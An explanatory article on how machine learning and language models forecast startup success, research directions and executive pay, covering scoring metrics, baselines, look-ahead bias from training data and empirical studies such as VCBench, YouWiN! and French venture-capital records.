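# Machine learning forecasts of long-term business outcomes: company success, innovation and executive pay

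## What is being forecast and how forecasts are scored

A machine learning forecast of a long-term business outcome is a computer program's estimate, based on past cases, of how a company, a technology or a pay plan will turn out years from now. Such forecasts are useful to venture capital firms (funds that buy stakes in young companies), corporate research departments and company boards. Much of the recent work uses language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text. Given a description of a company, they can produce a judgment or a probability.

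A forecast's horizon is the time between making it and learning the outcome, and a "long" horizon here means about two years or more. A forecast of tomorrow's weather can be scored tomorrow, but a 2018 forecast that a startup would succeed may not be scored until 2026.

### Three decisions

*VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) is a public test for predicting startup success, built from 9,000 anonymised profiles of company founders. A startup counts as a success if it sold or went public at more than $500 million, or raised more than that from investors. It counts as a failure if it raised a little money at the beginning but made little progress within eight years. By this standard, 1.9% of startups succeed, compared with 3.2% of those backed by Y Combinator, a programme that funds very young companies, and 5.6% of the top venture firms' early picks.

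A company choosing a research direction faces a similar problem with fewer cases to learn from. In July 2025 Stellantis, the carmaker behind Fiat, Jeep and Peugeot, ended its work on hydrogen fuel cells, although its new hydrogen vans were due to enter production that summer. It expected no adoption of such vans before the end of the decade, and it moved the research effort to other projects. General Motors made the same choice that October. GM (2025) called the path to a sustainable fuel-cell business "long and uncertain", pointed to 61 hydrogen stations in the United States against more than 250,000 charging locations, and put its research money into batteries, charging and electric cars. Only the Stellantis forecast has a date, so only it can be scored at a set time, and scoring it would still require deciding how many vans count as "adoption".

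In 2018 the board of Tesla, the electric-car maker, offered its chief executive, Elon Musk, share options in 12 portions, each covering 1% of the company's shares. Each portion unlocked only if Tesla added $50 billion in market value and also hit a target for revenue or profit. The options were worth up to $55.8 billion. Tesla had met every milestone by early 2023. A shareholder sued, and in *Tornetta v. Musk* the judge, McCormick (2024), cancelled the options. Musk already owned 21.9% of Tesla, so he stood to gain over $10 billion from each $50 billion rise without any new plan. McCormick wrote that the board never asked whether the plan was "even necessary for Tesla to retain Musk and achieve its goals", and that the defendants "made no effort to prove causation".

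The Delaware Supreme Court restored the options in December 2025, ruling that cancelling them was the wrong remedy, partly because it left Musk unpaid for six years of work (Ahmad, Bookout and colleagues, 2025, *Delaware Supreme Court Restores Musk's 2018 Pay Package*). The justices had "varying views" on whether the directors had breached their duties and did not decide the issue. McCormick's question about necessity is still a good one, regardless of the legal outcome.

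### Predicting and advising

The investor and the carmaker want to know what will happen, while Tesla's board needed to know what its own action would change. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the difference with two decisions about rain. A person who sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella needs only a good forecast. A policymaker in a drought is deciding whether to pay for a rain dance, which is worth the money only if dancing causes rain.

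They also put it as an equation. Let X be the action, Y the outcome and π the payoff. The gain from doing slightly more of X is

dπ/dX = ∂π/∂X + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X)

The term ∂π/∂X is the direct value of the action. It depends on the outcome Y, so estimating it requires a prediction of Y. An umbrella, for example, is very useful in rain and useless in sunshine. The term ∂Y/∂X is the causal effect, or the difference the action makes to Y. It is zero for an umbrella, which doesn't affect whether it rains. A rain dance has no direct value (∂π/∂X is zero), so its value depends entirely on whether it causes rain.

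A board setting a pay plan needs to forecast the company's value, because giving away 1% of the company costs shareholders more if it ends up huge. The board also needs to estimate how much of that value the plan would create. The other two decisions can also affect the outcome, unlike carrying an umbrella, which doesn't affect the rain. An investor's money and advice may help a startup, and a carmaker that drops hydrogen makes hydrogen vans a bit less likely. But a startup with several willing backers will probably do about as well with any of them, and both decisions depend mostly on the forecast.

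Even a very accurate forecasting model can get the causal effect wrong. *Everything Is Prediction*, a defence of prediction as the basis of statistics, nonetheless warns that some variables predict an outcome very well because they are consequences of it. Executive pay has many such variables. Musk's options vested because Tesla's market value rose, so a program that knew how many had vested could "predict" the rise almost perfectly but would be useless to a board designing the next plan.

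A model that uses only facts known in advance can still be a poor guide to decisions. *From algorithms to action*, which deals with medical care, notes that a model of patients' outcomes assumes doctors will keep choosing treatments as they always have. A model trained on companies likewise assumes that boards will keep setting pay as they always have, but a board that wants advice is usually considering a change. Athey (2017), in a draft of *The Impact of Machine Learning on Economics*, distinguishes finding the cases at risk from finding the cases where intervening would help most. A model might correctly predict that a company is headed for trouble even though changing the chief executive's pay would make no difference. Testing whether a pay change would help requires an experiment, or a historical accident that works like one.

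### What the different models do

Suppose a founder has an engineering degree and eleven years of work experience, and has sold one earlier company. In a traditional statistical model, an analyst decides which of these facts matter and how they combine, then uses data on past founders to estimate a weight for each. The resulting formula turns the facts into a probability. In principle the analyst picks one formula and estimates it once, but according to the published version of *The Impact of Machine Learning on Economics* (Athey, 2019), researchers often try dozens or hundreds of formulas and rarely report doing so.

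A machine learning program fits many formulas to one part of the data, checks each on cases it held back, and keeps the one that does best on those. This guards against overfitting, where a formula matches the quirks of old cases and fails on new ones. It also means accepting weights that a traditional analyst would call biased. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a regression that estimates one weight as 1, give or take 0.001, and another as 4, give or take 10. The second estimate is mostly noise, so a forecaster does better to shrink it towards zero. The weights then no longer have a reliable meaning of their own.

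Athey notes that "prediction" in machine learning means filling in the outcome for new cases drawn from the same population as the old ones, not forecasting the future. This difference matters for long-term forecasts. Most of the companies in *VCBench* date from 2010 to 2018, and an investor who relies on patterns from those years is assuming that today's founders succeed for the same reasons.

A language model can make a forecast from a text and a question, without a table of past founders. *Reasoning-Based AI for Startup Evaluation (R.A.I.S.E.)* (2025) uses a prompt that contains the founder's profile, a description of the startup and a written decision policy, and the model must answer HIGH or LOW with a brief explanation. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) showed models two project summaries of about 500 words each and asked which project would raise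 more money. They compared every pair among 30 projects in both orders, for a total of 870 comparisons per model, and ranked the projects by number of wins. Forecasts from language models risk look-ahead bias, because the training text may already contain the outcome.

Forecasters can also combine these approaches. Ihlamur (2026), in *When Career Data Runs Out*, turned the *VCBench* profiles into 28 facts and used them in a few fixed rules and a machine learning program. A third of the picks succeeded. Ihlamur then had a language model extract nine more facts from the written version of each profile. These accounted for 26% of the total importance in the program's forecasts, but the forecasts did not improve. The written profiles came from the same records as the 28 facts, so they added no new information.

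### Counting hits among 1,000 startups

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 startups, 20 will be very large eight years from now. The base rate, meaning the share of all cases in which the outcome occurs, is 2%, which is close to the real figure. A model picks 50 of the startups, and 4 of its picks are among those 20.

| | Became very large | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model picked | 4 | 46 | 50 |
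| Model passed over | 16 | 934 | 950 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Suppose a model picks 50 startups from a pool of 1,000 that contains 20 winners, and 4 of its picks are winners. Precision is the share of picks that turn out to be winners, here 4 out of 50, or 8%. Recall is the share of all winners that the model picked, here 4 out of 20, or 20%. Lift is precision divided by the base rate, which is the share of winners in the whole pool. Here the base rate is 2%, so lift is 4, meaning the model found four times as many winners as 50 random picks would on average.

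Accuracy is the share of all 1,000 verdicts that were right. The model was right about 4 winners and 934 other startups, so its accuracy was 93.8%. A rule that rejects every startup would be right 980 times, for an accuracy of 98%. That is about four points higher than the useful model's accuracy, even though the rule would never find a winner.

This mistake is old. In 1884 John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps began issuing tornado forecasts. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts* lists 2,803 forecasts, of which 100 were for a tornado. Of those 100, 28 were correct, and 51 tornadoes occurred in all. Finley was right 96.6% of the time, but a critic pointed out that saying "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time. Yet Finley had real skill. The base rate was 1.8%, almost the same as for giant startups, so his precision of 28% was a lift of about 15.

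A model that forecasts startup outcomes can be accurate overall and still miss most of the rare ones. A survey table in *DIALECTIC* (2026) includes a 2019 study by Arroyo and colleagues whose best model forecast what would happen to young companies over three years with 82% accuracy but identified only 3% of the acquisitions. Most of its correct forecasts were for companies to which nothing happened.

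Precision and recall pull against each other, and a forecaster can buy one with the other. In the *VCBench* tests, the language model DeepSeek-V3 had a precision of 59.1% and a recall of 3.0%. Over all 9,000 founders that is roughly 41 picks and 24 winners, with nearly 800 winners missed. Gemini-2.5-Flash went the other way, with a recall of 69.1% and a precision of 12.6%, hardly better than the 9% base rate of the test. To put such different forecasters in one list, Chen and colleagues combine the two numbers (P for precision, R for recall) in a score that gives precision twice the weight:

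F0.5 = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R)

The model in the 1,000-startup example gets about 9%. Chen and colleagues justify the weighting by saying that a bad investment costs more than a missed one. That seems debatable, because a few companies bring in most of the money in startup investing.

Chen and colleagues' test had a 9% base rate of success, far above the 1.9% of real startups that succeed. GPT-4o, which had the best combined score, reached a precision of 29.1% on that test. If it flagged the same share of successes and the same share of failures among real startups, its precision would drop to about 7%, because there would be many more failures for each success.

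### Scoring a ranking or a probability

Some forecasters put cases in order instead of picking a few. Rank correlation measures how well the predicted order agrees with the actual one, from −1 for exactly backwards through 0 for chance to 1 for perfect. The usual version, Spearman's, is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of cases and d is the gap between a case's predicted and actual place. With five startups, swapping the top two by mistake gives 0.9. Swapping the best and the worst gives −0.6, because squaring punishes big misplacements.

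Csaszar and colleagues used this measure on 30 technology projects that were still raising money on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site, so the horizon was only weeks. The best language model scored 0.74. Three investors with MBA training scored between 0.04 and 0.45, and the pooled judgments of 346 managers scored 0.19. But an investor makes no money from ranking the weak projects correctly. The managers' top five captured 85% of the money raised by the true top five, while the best investor's top five captured only 50%, even though that investor's overall ranking was much better. The managers' mistakes were mostly about mediocre projects.

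The Brier score measures forecasts stated as probabilities. It is the average squared gap between the probability and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. In the example of 1,000 startups, giving every startup a 2% chance scores 0.0196. If the model gives its 50 picks an 8% chance and the rest 1.7%, and those rates turn out to be right, it scores 0.0194. A lift of 4 therefore improves the Brier score by only about 1%, which is easy to overlook. Overconfidence has a much larger effect. If the model gives its 50 picks a 100% chance and the rest 0%, it scores 0.062, about three times the score from using the 2% base rate for every startup.

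### Better than what?

Any of these scores should be compared with that of at least one simple rule that a sensible person might use. Comparing a model with a rule that rejects everyone can expose a misleading accuracy figure, but a more realistic rule for an investor is to back founders who have sold a company before. If that rule found 4 winners in 50 picks and the model found no more, the investor would have no reason to pay for the model.

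The choice of baseline can make a result look stronger. Ihlamur reports a combined score of 30.3%, 17.7 points above a language model given the profiles without examples or training. The lead would be about 5 points over the 25.1% that GPT-4o scored in the tests by Chen and colleagues, though this comparison is rough because those tests used a different subset of the data.

Human experts are an important benchmark because a model would replace or assist them, and they are much harder to beat than chance. An expert with the top venture firms' lift of 2.9 would find about 3 winners on average when picking 50 of the 1,000 startups. The model found 4. Random picking would find 4 or more less than 2% of the time, so the model very likely has some skill. But the expert would find 4 or more about a third of the time, so a test with 20 winners is too small to show which of the two is better, even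 after an eight-year wait.

The comparison also has to be fair to both people and models. Csaszar and colleagues gave both the same summaries, but the figures for venture firms in *VCBench* come from real investments. Those investors had met the founders, so they had more information than the models, but they could invest only where the founders would take their money. They may also have helped the companies grow, so some of their 5.6% may reflect that help rather than accurate forecasting.

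## Setting up a test that hindsight cannot spoil

A lift of 4 is not evidence of forecasting skill if the model already had the list of winners. Most tests of long-term forecasts are back-tests. The tester gives the model facts about companies from, say, 2015 and scores its answers against what has happened since. This avoids years of waiting, but the outcomes already exist when the tester builds the test. They can leak into it through the choice of companies, the data or the model itself. The resulting false accuracy is called look-ahead bias.

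### Choosing the outcome

A hypothetical startup takes its first outside money and launches a product in the same month. Fourteen months later it raises a Series A, usually a startup's first large round from venture capital firms. It raises $60 million in total, never makes a profit, and sells itself for $40 million in its seventh year.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Did it raise a Series A within 12 months? | No |
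| Did it raise a Series A within 18 months? | Yes |
| Was it still operating after five years? | Yes |
| Had it sold or gone public within eight years? | Yes |
| Did it ever make a profit? | No |
| Did its investors, taken together, get their money back? | No |

The two Series A questions come from real tests. *Beyond Isolated Investor* (2025) gives startups 12 months from their first funding to raise a Series A, and *PHBench* (2026) gives them 18 months from their launch on Product Hunt, a website where people present new products. A model could do well on either test and still predict profit or investor returns poorly. Whether a startup raises money soon depends on what investors think of it, and they can be wrong. Survival depends more on the business, but a company can survive with three employees and no growth. Investor return is closest to what a venture fund cares about, but it depends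 on the price the fund paid, which is often private.

In preregistered experiments, with the plan recorded in advance, Kleinert and colleagues asked language models to evaluate 171 past venture pitches as investments and predict whether the ventures would survive. They compared the answers with the money each venture had raised, its later survival and the ratings of human investors. The models' evaluations matched the fundraising well. Their survival predictions also looked accurate, but largely because the training data included online information about some of the ventures.

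Survival could leak in this way because a company that stays in business keeps producing web pages and news, so the amount of text about it is a clue to whether it survived. The fundraising result is more believable, partly because the Kickstarter tournament run by Csaszar and colleagues, where the outcomes didn't exist yet, supports it. Fundraising is also easier to predict from a pitch, because the investors were reacting to a text, and a language model can estimate how people will react to a text without knowing whether the business will work.

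Kleinert and colleagues also varied the information in the prompts. Adding scientific, contextual or social details could improve the evaluations, but it could also cause anchoring (staying too close to a number given earlier) and herding (following other people's choices). So a tester who tries many prompts and reports only the best one can make a model look better than it is, even with the outcome fixed.

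### Choosing the horizon and the companies

Almost every newly funded startup is still alive three months later, so a model could score well on a three-month survival test by always answering "yes". Small dating errors also matter more over short horizons. An error of three months is a sixth of an 18-month window but only about 3% of an eight-year one. *PHBench* dates funding rounds by their public announcements, which typically come one to three months after a round closes. If a startup closed its round a month before launching and announced it a month after, the test would treat the funding as a future event even though the round had closed before the launch.

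The choice of companies can distort a test more. Many of these tests use Crunchbase, an online database of startups. Its coverage is better for American companies with institutional investors, according to *PHBench*, which found no Crunchbase record for about 80% of the launches with live websites. *PHBench* counts all of those as unfunded, although some did raise money. *Predicting success in the worldwide start-up network* (2019) used Crunchbase records that contributors such as incubators and venture funds had entered by hand. Many contained very little information, and the researchers dropped them. This is a sensible way to clean data, but it can remove startups that folded in their first year, because they tend to leave nearly empty records.

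In the earlier example of 1,000 startups, 4 of the model's 50 picks were winners, a precision of 8%. Suppose that 60% of the losers never entered the database, including 60% of those the model picked. About 18 of its 46 bad picks remain, so its precision rises to about 18% even though the model is no better. Lift is a safer measure here because the base rate rises too, so lift only changes from 4 to about 3.7.

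A test can also leave out companies with middling outcomes. The invented startup above would fit neither group in *VCBench*, because it raised a good deal of money and then sold, but for far less than $500 million. Future giants are easier to distinguish from companies that achieved little than from companies that did fairly well, and investors have to make both distinctions.

### How later facts get into old data

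Every input should be as it stood on the forecast date. *PHBench* includes the number of followers that each product's makers have on Product Hunt, but it uses counts collected in 2026. For a product launched in 2019, the count includes about seven years of later growth. A founder whose company succeeded probably gained followers because of it, so the count is partly a consequence of success, as Musk's vested options were.

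Official figures are sometimes revised later as well. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal. In 2002 Enron drastically revised its earnings for 1998 to 2001, and many databases no longer carry the original numbers. A back-test that uses the revised earnings would give the model a warning that no investor had in 2000.

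Hindsight can also affect which questions a tester asks. If a company shuts down early in 2025, journalists write less about it afterwards, so a tester who builds questions from later news is unlikely to ask about its revenue for that autumn. The question would have been reasonable in 2024, and the correct answer would have been zero.

Sometimes the answer to a question can be inferred because the tester is already able to score it. Suppose a tester in 2026 collects old questions with known answers, including "Will this startup go public before 2030?" Nobody could confirm a "no" before 2030 unless the startup had shut down or been bought, so in all other cases the answer must be yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known forecasting dataset had resolved early in this way, and that at least 10% in another were trivial for the same reason. Testers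 can avoid this problem by keeping only questions for which they could have confirmed either answer by now.

Forecasting systems that search the web can also pick up information from after the forecast date. Search engines let users restrict results by date, but pages change without getting a new date. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the winner of the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and allowed only results from before the October announcement. One result was dated January but mentioned the prize. The ranking of results can also reflect later events. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before the pandemic still prominently showed the city's virology institute, which few people outside China had heard of then. A startup that later became famous could rank higher in the same way, even if every page about it were old.

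### What language models learn in training

A statistical program trained on a table of founders has only the facts in the table. A language model also brings whatever its training text contained, including articles written after the outcome. Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, define the problem by splitting an outcome Y into two parts:

Y = μ(X, I) + ε

X is the text that the model receives, such as a company report, and I is the information available on the forecast date. μ is the best forecast anyone could make from X and I, and ε is the part of the outcome that nobody could have foreseen. A good forecaster gets close to μ. If a model's forecasts correlate with ε over many cases, the model has information from the future, because forecasts made only from X and I cannot predict ε.

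Nobody can observe ε directly, so Sarkar and Vafa looked for mentions of things that a forecaster could not have known. They took 1,000 earnings calls (conference calls in which managers discuss results with investors) from September to November 2019 and asked Llama 2, a language model from Meta, to predict each company's risks for 2020. When told to consider only information up to the date of the call, the model mentioned "COVID-19", a term that did not yet exist, in 6.8% of its answers, compared with 12.2% without that instruction.

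Those answers are at least easy to catch. More worryingly, the phrases "pandemic", "disease outbreak" or "supply chain" appeared in 26.6% of the risk forecasts for 2020, compared with 19.7% of those for 2019. Any single mention of supply chains looks like good judgment, and only the comparison between years suggests that some mentions came from hindsight.

They also gave the model short biographies of the two leading candidates in elections for the US House of Representatives. Even in races decided by 0.5% to 2%, which political scientists commonly treat as close to coin tosses, the model picked the winner 70% to 80% of the time.

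### How much accuracy comes from memory

Finding a leak doesn't tell us how much it inflates a score. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, measured this by asking Llama 3.3 whether a company's share price rose or fell on a given day, with nothing to go on but the company's name, its stock-market symbol and the date. The model could answer "up", "down" or "unknown". The probability it gave to the first two is their measure of recall:

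LAP = P(up) + P(down)

In July 2020 Kodak, the camera company, announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose about 318% the next trading day. Given only the company's name and the date, Llama 3.3 assigned a probability of about 0.9999 to "up". Average recall was well above zero through 2023 and almost zero in 2024, just after the model's training data ended.

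Gao and colleagues then had the model forecast share prices from news headlines, and estimated

outcome = a + b × forecast + c × LAP + d × (forecast × LAP)

If d is positive, the forecasts work better where the model recalls more, which memory would produce but reasoning alone would not. The estimate was positive. A typical increase in recall (one standard deviation) raised the forecast's apparent effect by about 32% for returns one day ahead and by about 12% for companies' capital spending two quarters ahead. In data from after the training cutoff, d was statistically indistinguishable from zero. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because recall was near zero for almost every company by then, which left little variation for estimating d.

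In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran five published trading systems, all using GPT-4o, through two half-year periods in which the market rose by about the same amount. The first, in 2021, was well inside the model's training data, and the second, in late 2024, came after that data ended. The systems' returns were between 50% and 72% lower in the second period. Sarkar and Vafa point out that a drop like this could also mean that the later period was harder to forecast. But Li and colleagues also tampered with the inputs, for example by removing important events or replacing real prices with random ones. Between 69% and 82% of the predictions stayed the same, so the systems were probably not using the inputs much.

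*DatedGPT* (2026) comes closest to a controlled experiment because it compares versions of the same models trained with and without text from the future. In a share-trading test, training on future text raised average returns by about 10% for one model, 17% for another and 64% for a third. A fourth, ChronoGPT, showed no such gain, but it performed poorly anyway.

The forecasts in Gao and colleagues' study were for a day or half a year ahead. The inflation could be quite different for forecasts of a startup's outcome over eight years, and it is probably worse, because thousands of articles describe how a startup became a giant, while a one-day move in an ordinary share gets only a line or two of news.

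### The remedies and what they cost

The easiest remedy is to split the data by date, training on older companies and testing on newer ones. *DIALECTIC* also uses one copy of Crunchbase saved in January 2022, another saved in September 2025, and archived versions of startups' websites from before their first funding round. Saved copies prevent the follower problem because nobody can update them. For a program that uses only tabular data, a date split with saved copies can give a test reasonably free of hindsight over many years, although the analyst who chooses which facts to include still knows which kinds of company did well.

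Splitting a dataset by date does not remove later outcomes from the text a language model was trained on. *Beyond Isolated Investor* divides its data strictly by time, but one of its tests uses a copy of Crunchbase from 2013. The paper acknowledges that the models' training text may include this history and calls leakage in that test "unavoidable".

Another approach is to remove company names. When Sarkar and Vafa deleted them from earnings calls, GPT-4 could still identify the company 70% of the time, and 61% of the time when they deleted product names too. Removing names also loses useful context, because "slow and steady" means something different for a manufacturer than for a technology company.

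Chen and colleagues had more success with the founder profiles in *VCBench*. They removed names, places and dates, grouped job lengths into ranges, and then asked models to identify 300 successful founders. These changes cut the share identified from 17.2% to 1.3% without web access, and from 77% to 15.1% with web search.

A rate of 1.3% can matter a lot for a model that makes very few picks, though it hardly matters for one with high recall. DeepSeek-V3, the most precise model on that test, found only 3.0% of the winners, so if it recognised 1.3% of them, recognition could account for over 40% of its correct picks. This is a worst case, since a different DeepSeek model took the identification test, and Chen and colleagues found no explicit identifications when they read the models' reasoning on one part of the data. They also removed founders whom the models had identified at least twice.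 That reduces leakage, but it also removes some of the most recognisable successes, so the test no longer covers quite the same population.

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, are more pessimistic about all such fixes. They argue that once a model has seen an outcome, any forecast it gives could reflect skill or memory, and that the recall a tester detects is only a lower bound on what the model has stored. This seems right for a single forecast. Over thousands of forecasts, a method like Gao and colleagues' can still show that memory is contributing, but failing to detect memory doesn't prove that it played no part.

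One way to avoid this problem is to use a model trained only on text from before the forecast period. *NoLBERT* (2025) is a language model trained only on text from 1976 to 1995, so a researcher could in principle use it to forecast the next 20 years and score the results immediately. The narrow window also avoids what the paper calls lookback bias, where a model mixes up old and new meanings of a phrase such as "running a program", which once meant organising an event. But the archive must be free of hindsight too. Sarkar and Vafa note that if it contains only articles about firms that survived, the model will be too optimistic about small firms, even if every article predates the forecast period.

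Such models are weak, however. *DatedGPT* trains a model from scratch for each cutoff year, on about 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Gao and colleagues mention a larger effort that trained a model with 4 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) on a trillion tokens, but Llama 3.3 has 70 billion parameters. If a small model with a 1995 cutoff fails, we learn little about what today's best models could do.

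A tester who wants to use a strong model can restrict the test to outcomes that came after its training. The official cutoff date is an unreliable boundary. Paleka and colleagues found that GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, responded that it had no information about a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents that November. When the prompt gave the cutoff as November, the model gave the correct date. This may have been a guess, since the press had already reported plans for a meeting. The release date is safer, provided that the model has no web search and the developer hasn't added recent news to its standing instructions.

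Paleka and colleagues call prospective tests, in which forecasters commit to their answers before anyone can know the outcome, the gold standard. Csaszar and colleagues ran one on crowdfunding. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy* (2026) does the same for economic indicators, collecting the models' estimates before the official release. Models can't have memorized outcomes that aren't known yet, so these tests need no masking or special models, but researchers have to wait for the results.

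### Why the clean tests are short

A prospective test takes as long as the period it forecasts. For crowdfunding or an economic indicator, that period is a few weeks or months at most. For founders, Chen and colleagues put it at 8 to 12 years, so they consider it impractical to keep replacing old test cases with new ones.

An eight-year test that finished in December 2026 would have had to start in December 2018, before OpenAI released GPT-2. Even if the test was run well, its results would be of little use to someone choosing investments today, because they would describe a language model from 2018. A ten-year test that starts now will have the same problem when it ends in 2036.

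One way to avoid the wait is to test an older model on what has happened since its release. For example, the version of GPT-4o that Paleka and colleagues used came out in August 2024. A tester could give it company descriptions from that month and score its forecasts now, at a horizon of a little over two years. But a horizon free of hindsight can't be longer than the model's age, so it is always shortest for the newest models, which people most want to know about.

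This leaves three flawed kinds of evidence about long-term forecasting by language models: clean tests of current models over weeks or months, clean tests of old or weak models over years, and back-tests of strong models over years with an unknown amount of leakage. A good result in a clean short-term test makes a good back-test result more believable, but only if the outcomes are similar, and raising money on Kickstarter is not very similar to building a company worth $500 million.

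### Judging a claimed result

Someone reading that a model "predicts startup success" can learn most of what matters from a few questions:

- What counted as success, and over what horizon? A result for fundraising within a year doesn't carry over to survival or returns.
- Which companies are missing from the data? Lost failures inflate precision, so the base rate in the test should be close to the real one, or the report should at least give both.
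- Did every input exist in that form on the forecast date? Follower counts, revised accounts and current web pages are common offenders.
- Could the tester have confirmed either answer by the time of scoring?
- Did the outcomes happen after the model's release? If not, the testers should report results from before and after its cutoff separately.
- How often does the model recognise the companies or founders? The figure to compare this with is the model's recall.
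- Does the result hold in more than one period? Paleka and colleagues warn that one lucky bet can decide many forecasts at once. A model that favoured every AI startup before the AI boom would look brilliant on companies from those years, and only a different period could show whether it knew anything else.

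## Forecasting which new ventures will succeed

In 2011 almost 24,000 Nigerians applied to YouWiN!, the world's largest business plan competition. About 1,200 won grants averaging nearly $50,000 to start or expand a business. Twenty judges who knew the local business world scored the plans that passed an early screening. The plans averaged 13,000 words, and judges typically spent 30 to 45 minutes on each. In *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard*, McKenzie and Sansone compared these scores with surveys conducted three years later of about 2,100 of the businesses.

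The grants helped businesses survive, so McKenzie and Sansone analysed winners and non-winners separately. The judges' scores did not predict survival, sales or profits in either group. Winners with higher scores had slightly more employees, but they had also received larger grants, and the link weakened after controlling for grant size.

Data did only a little better. Three machine learning programs searched 566 facts from application forms and surveys, down to the particular wrong answers that people chose in an ability test. For comparison, two formulas by economists used only a few facts, such as age, sex, ability and industry. This is how often each method was right about whether a non-winner's business would be operating after three years:

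| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Always answering "yes" | 58.8% |
| Judges' scores | No better than 58.8% |
| Machine learning programs | 60.2% to 66.2% |
| Economists' formulas | 63.9% and 67.1% |
| One ability test | 67.1% |

The ability test, which asks people to complete abstract patterns, did as well alone as any of the more complicated methods, though each figure comes from only about 200 businesses, so gaps of a few points mean little. Interviewers gave the test after the competition, so the scores weren't available on the forecast date. McKenzie and Sansone assume that people would have scored the same when they applied, which seems reasonable for abstract reasoning.

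An investor cares more about finding the few best businesses. The judges' scores identified 13% to 16% of the businesses that ended up in the top tenth for employment or profits, compared with 10% by chance. Most of the other methods found about 20%, and one program found a third of the top employers. Even so, the programs' selections were useful. Among non-winners, the tenth of businesses that the programs ranked highest earned three to four times the profits of a random tenth, while the judges' choices earned twice as much as a random tenth. These estimates are very uncertain because each top tenth contained only about 21 businesses.

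The results were probably weak because everyone in the data had already passed a screening. Only 5.5% of young Nigerians had a university education, compared with 64% of those who reached the training stage of the competition. Education might well help distinguish good prospects from bad ones in the whole population, but McKenzie and Sansone found it almost useless for doing so among people who had passed the screening. More data of the same kind probably wouldn't have helped much, since accuracy stopped improving well before the programs had used all the available data. But none of the programs read the business plans, which a language model could now do.

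### The companies that investors pass over

Most data on startups covers companies that investors chose to fund. It can show that an investor's picks did badly, but not whether the rejected companies would have done better. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Machine Learning About Venture Capital Choices* (Lyonnet and Stern, 2025) largely avoids it by using French surveys and tax records, which cover new companies whether or not they have investors.

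Lyonnet and Stern's data contains 121,936 companies. They trained a program on those that started in 1998, 2002 and 2006, then had it forecast the five-year revenue of 37,353 companies that started in 2010. The program used facts that an investor could learn at a first meeting, such as the founder's education and experience, the industry and any plans to hire. Venture capitalists had backed 120 of the 2010 companies, so they compared those with the program's top 120.

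The program's picks did much better. On a logarithmic scale that counts failed companies as zero, their average revenue was 6.05, compared with 2.82 for the venture-backed companies and 2.43 for all new companies. Venture capitalists beat the average only slightly. The published averages imply that about 69% of their companies survived for five years, compared with 66% of all new companies.

The forecasts had a small timing problem, because nobody in 2010 could have known the 2011 revenue of companies that started in 2006. This probably made little difference, because the forecasts stayed accurate when Lyonnet and Stern left out any one of the training years.

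A more serious objection is that venture capitalists aren't looking for revenue. A wholesaler can have high sales in its fifth year but no prospect of becoming very large, and an investor would be right to turn it down. To address this, Lyonnet and Stern made the program choose companies in the same industries and places as the venture-backed ones, or with similar ambitions and financing problems. This narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

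They also estimated what investors would have earned:

return multiple = ownership share × industry revenue multiple × revenue / investment

The "industry revenue multiple" is the typical ratio of a company's sale price to its revenue. By this estimate, choosing the best prospects in the same industries and places would have raised the return multiple by 50%, and dropping the half of the portfolio with the worst forecasts would have raised it by 40%. Lyonnet and Stern had actual revenue data for these companies, but they had to fill in the prices and ownership shares from other deals.

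I would put more weight on a simpler test.

Among the 120 companies that venture capitalists backed, the program's forecasts still separated many of the weak ones from the strong ones in advance. Investors' access to companies can't explain this, since they had already chosen these ones. This is strong evidence that venture capitalists back predictably poor companies. The evidence that they miss predictably good ones is weaker, because the data doesn't show which founders wanted venture capital or would have accepted it.

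The program also lost its lead when Lyonnet and Stern trained it to predict exits (sales of the company or stock-market listings), which is how investors usually get paid. Its picks had the same number of exits as the venture capitalists'. But venture capitalists push their companies towards exits, so this result may overstate how well they choose companies.

Some of the investors' mistakes followed a pattern of favoring graduates of France's elite schools and companies in Paris. These graduates ran 27% of the venture-backed companies but only 11% of the program's picks, and 21% of the venture-backed companies were in Paris, compared with 7% of the program's picks. An elite degree is associated with success, but investors gave it too much weight, backing these graduates about three times as often as their companies' forecast chances of an exit would justify.

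### Forecasts from funding records and company descriptions

Researchers studying American startups usually have to rely on Crunchbase, which has gaps in its coverage. Bissoto (2024), in *Venture Selection Via Machine Learning*, trained programs on funding rounds from 1995 to 2011 and had them pick from the rounds of 2012 to 2015. A pick was a success if the company eventually went public, so the forecast horizon varied and could be many years. The main reported result is that the programs put 55% more money into successes and 52% less into failures than an "average investor" would.

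This "average investor" chooses at random, so the result shows that the programs beat chance, not that they beat investors. It also combines two quite different results. The table gives the money raised by the companies that a random forest picked (a random forest is a program that pools the verdicts of many decision trees), next to the money raised by random picks:

| | Into successes | Into failures | Share into successes |
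|---|---|---|---|
| Up to Series B: random forest | $4.6 billion | $8.3 billion | 35% |
| Up to Series B: random picks | $5.2 billion | $28.7 billion | 15% |
| Series C and later: random forest | $21.8 billion | $16.8 billion | 57% |
| Series C and later: random picks | $11.7 billion | $23.1 billion | 34% |

The entire 55% gain comes from the later rounds, when companies are no longer very new. In the early rounds, the random forest put slightly less money into successes than random picking did, but it was still much better because it avoided most of the failures.

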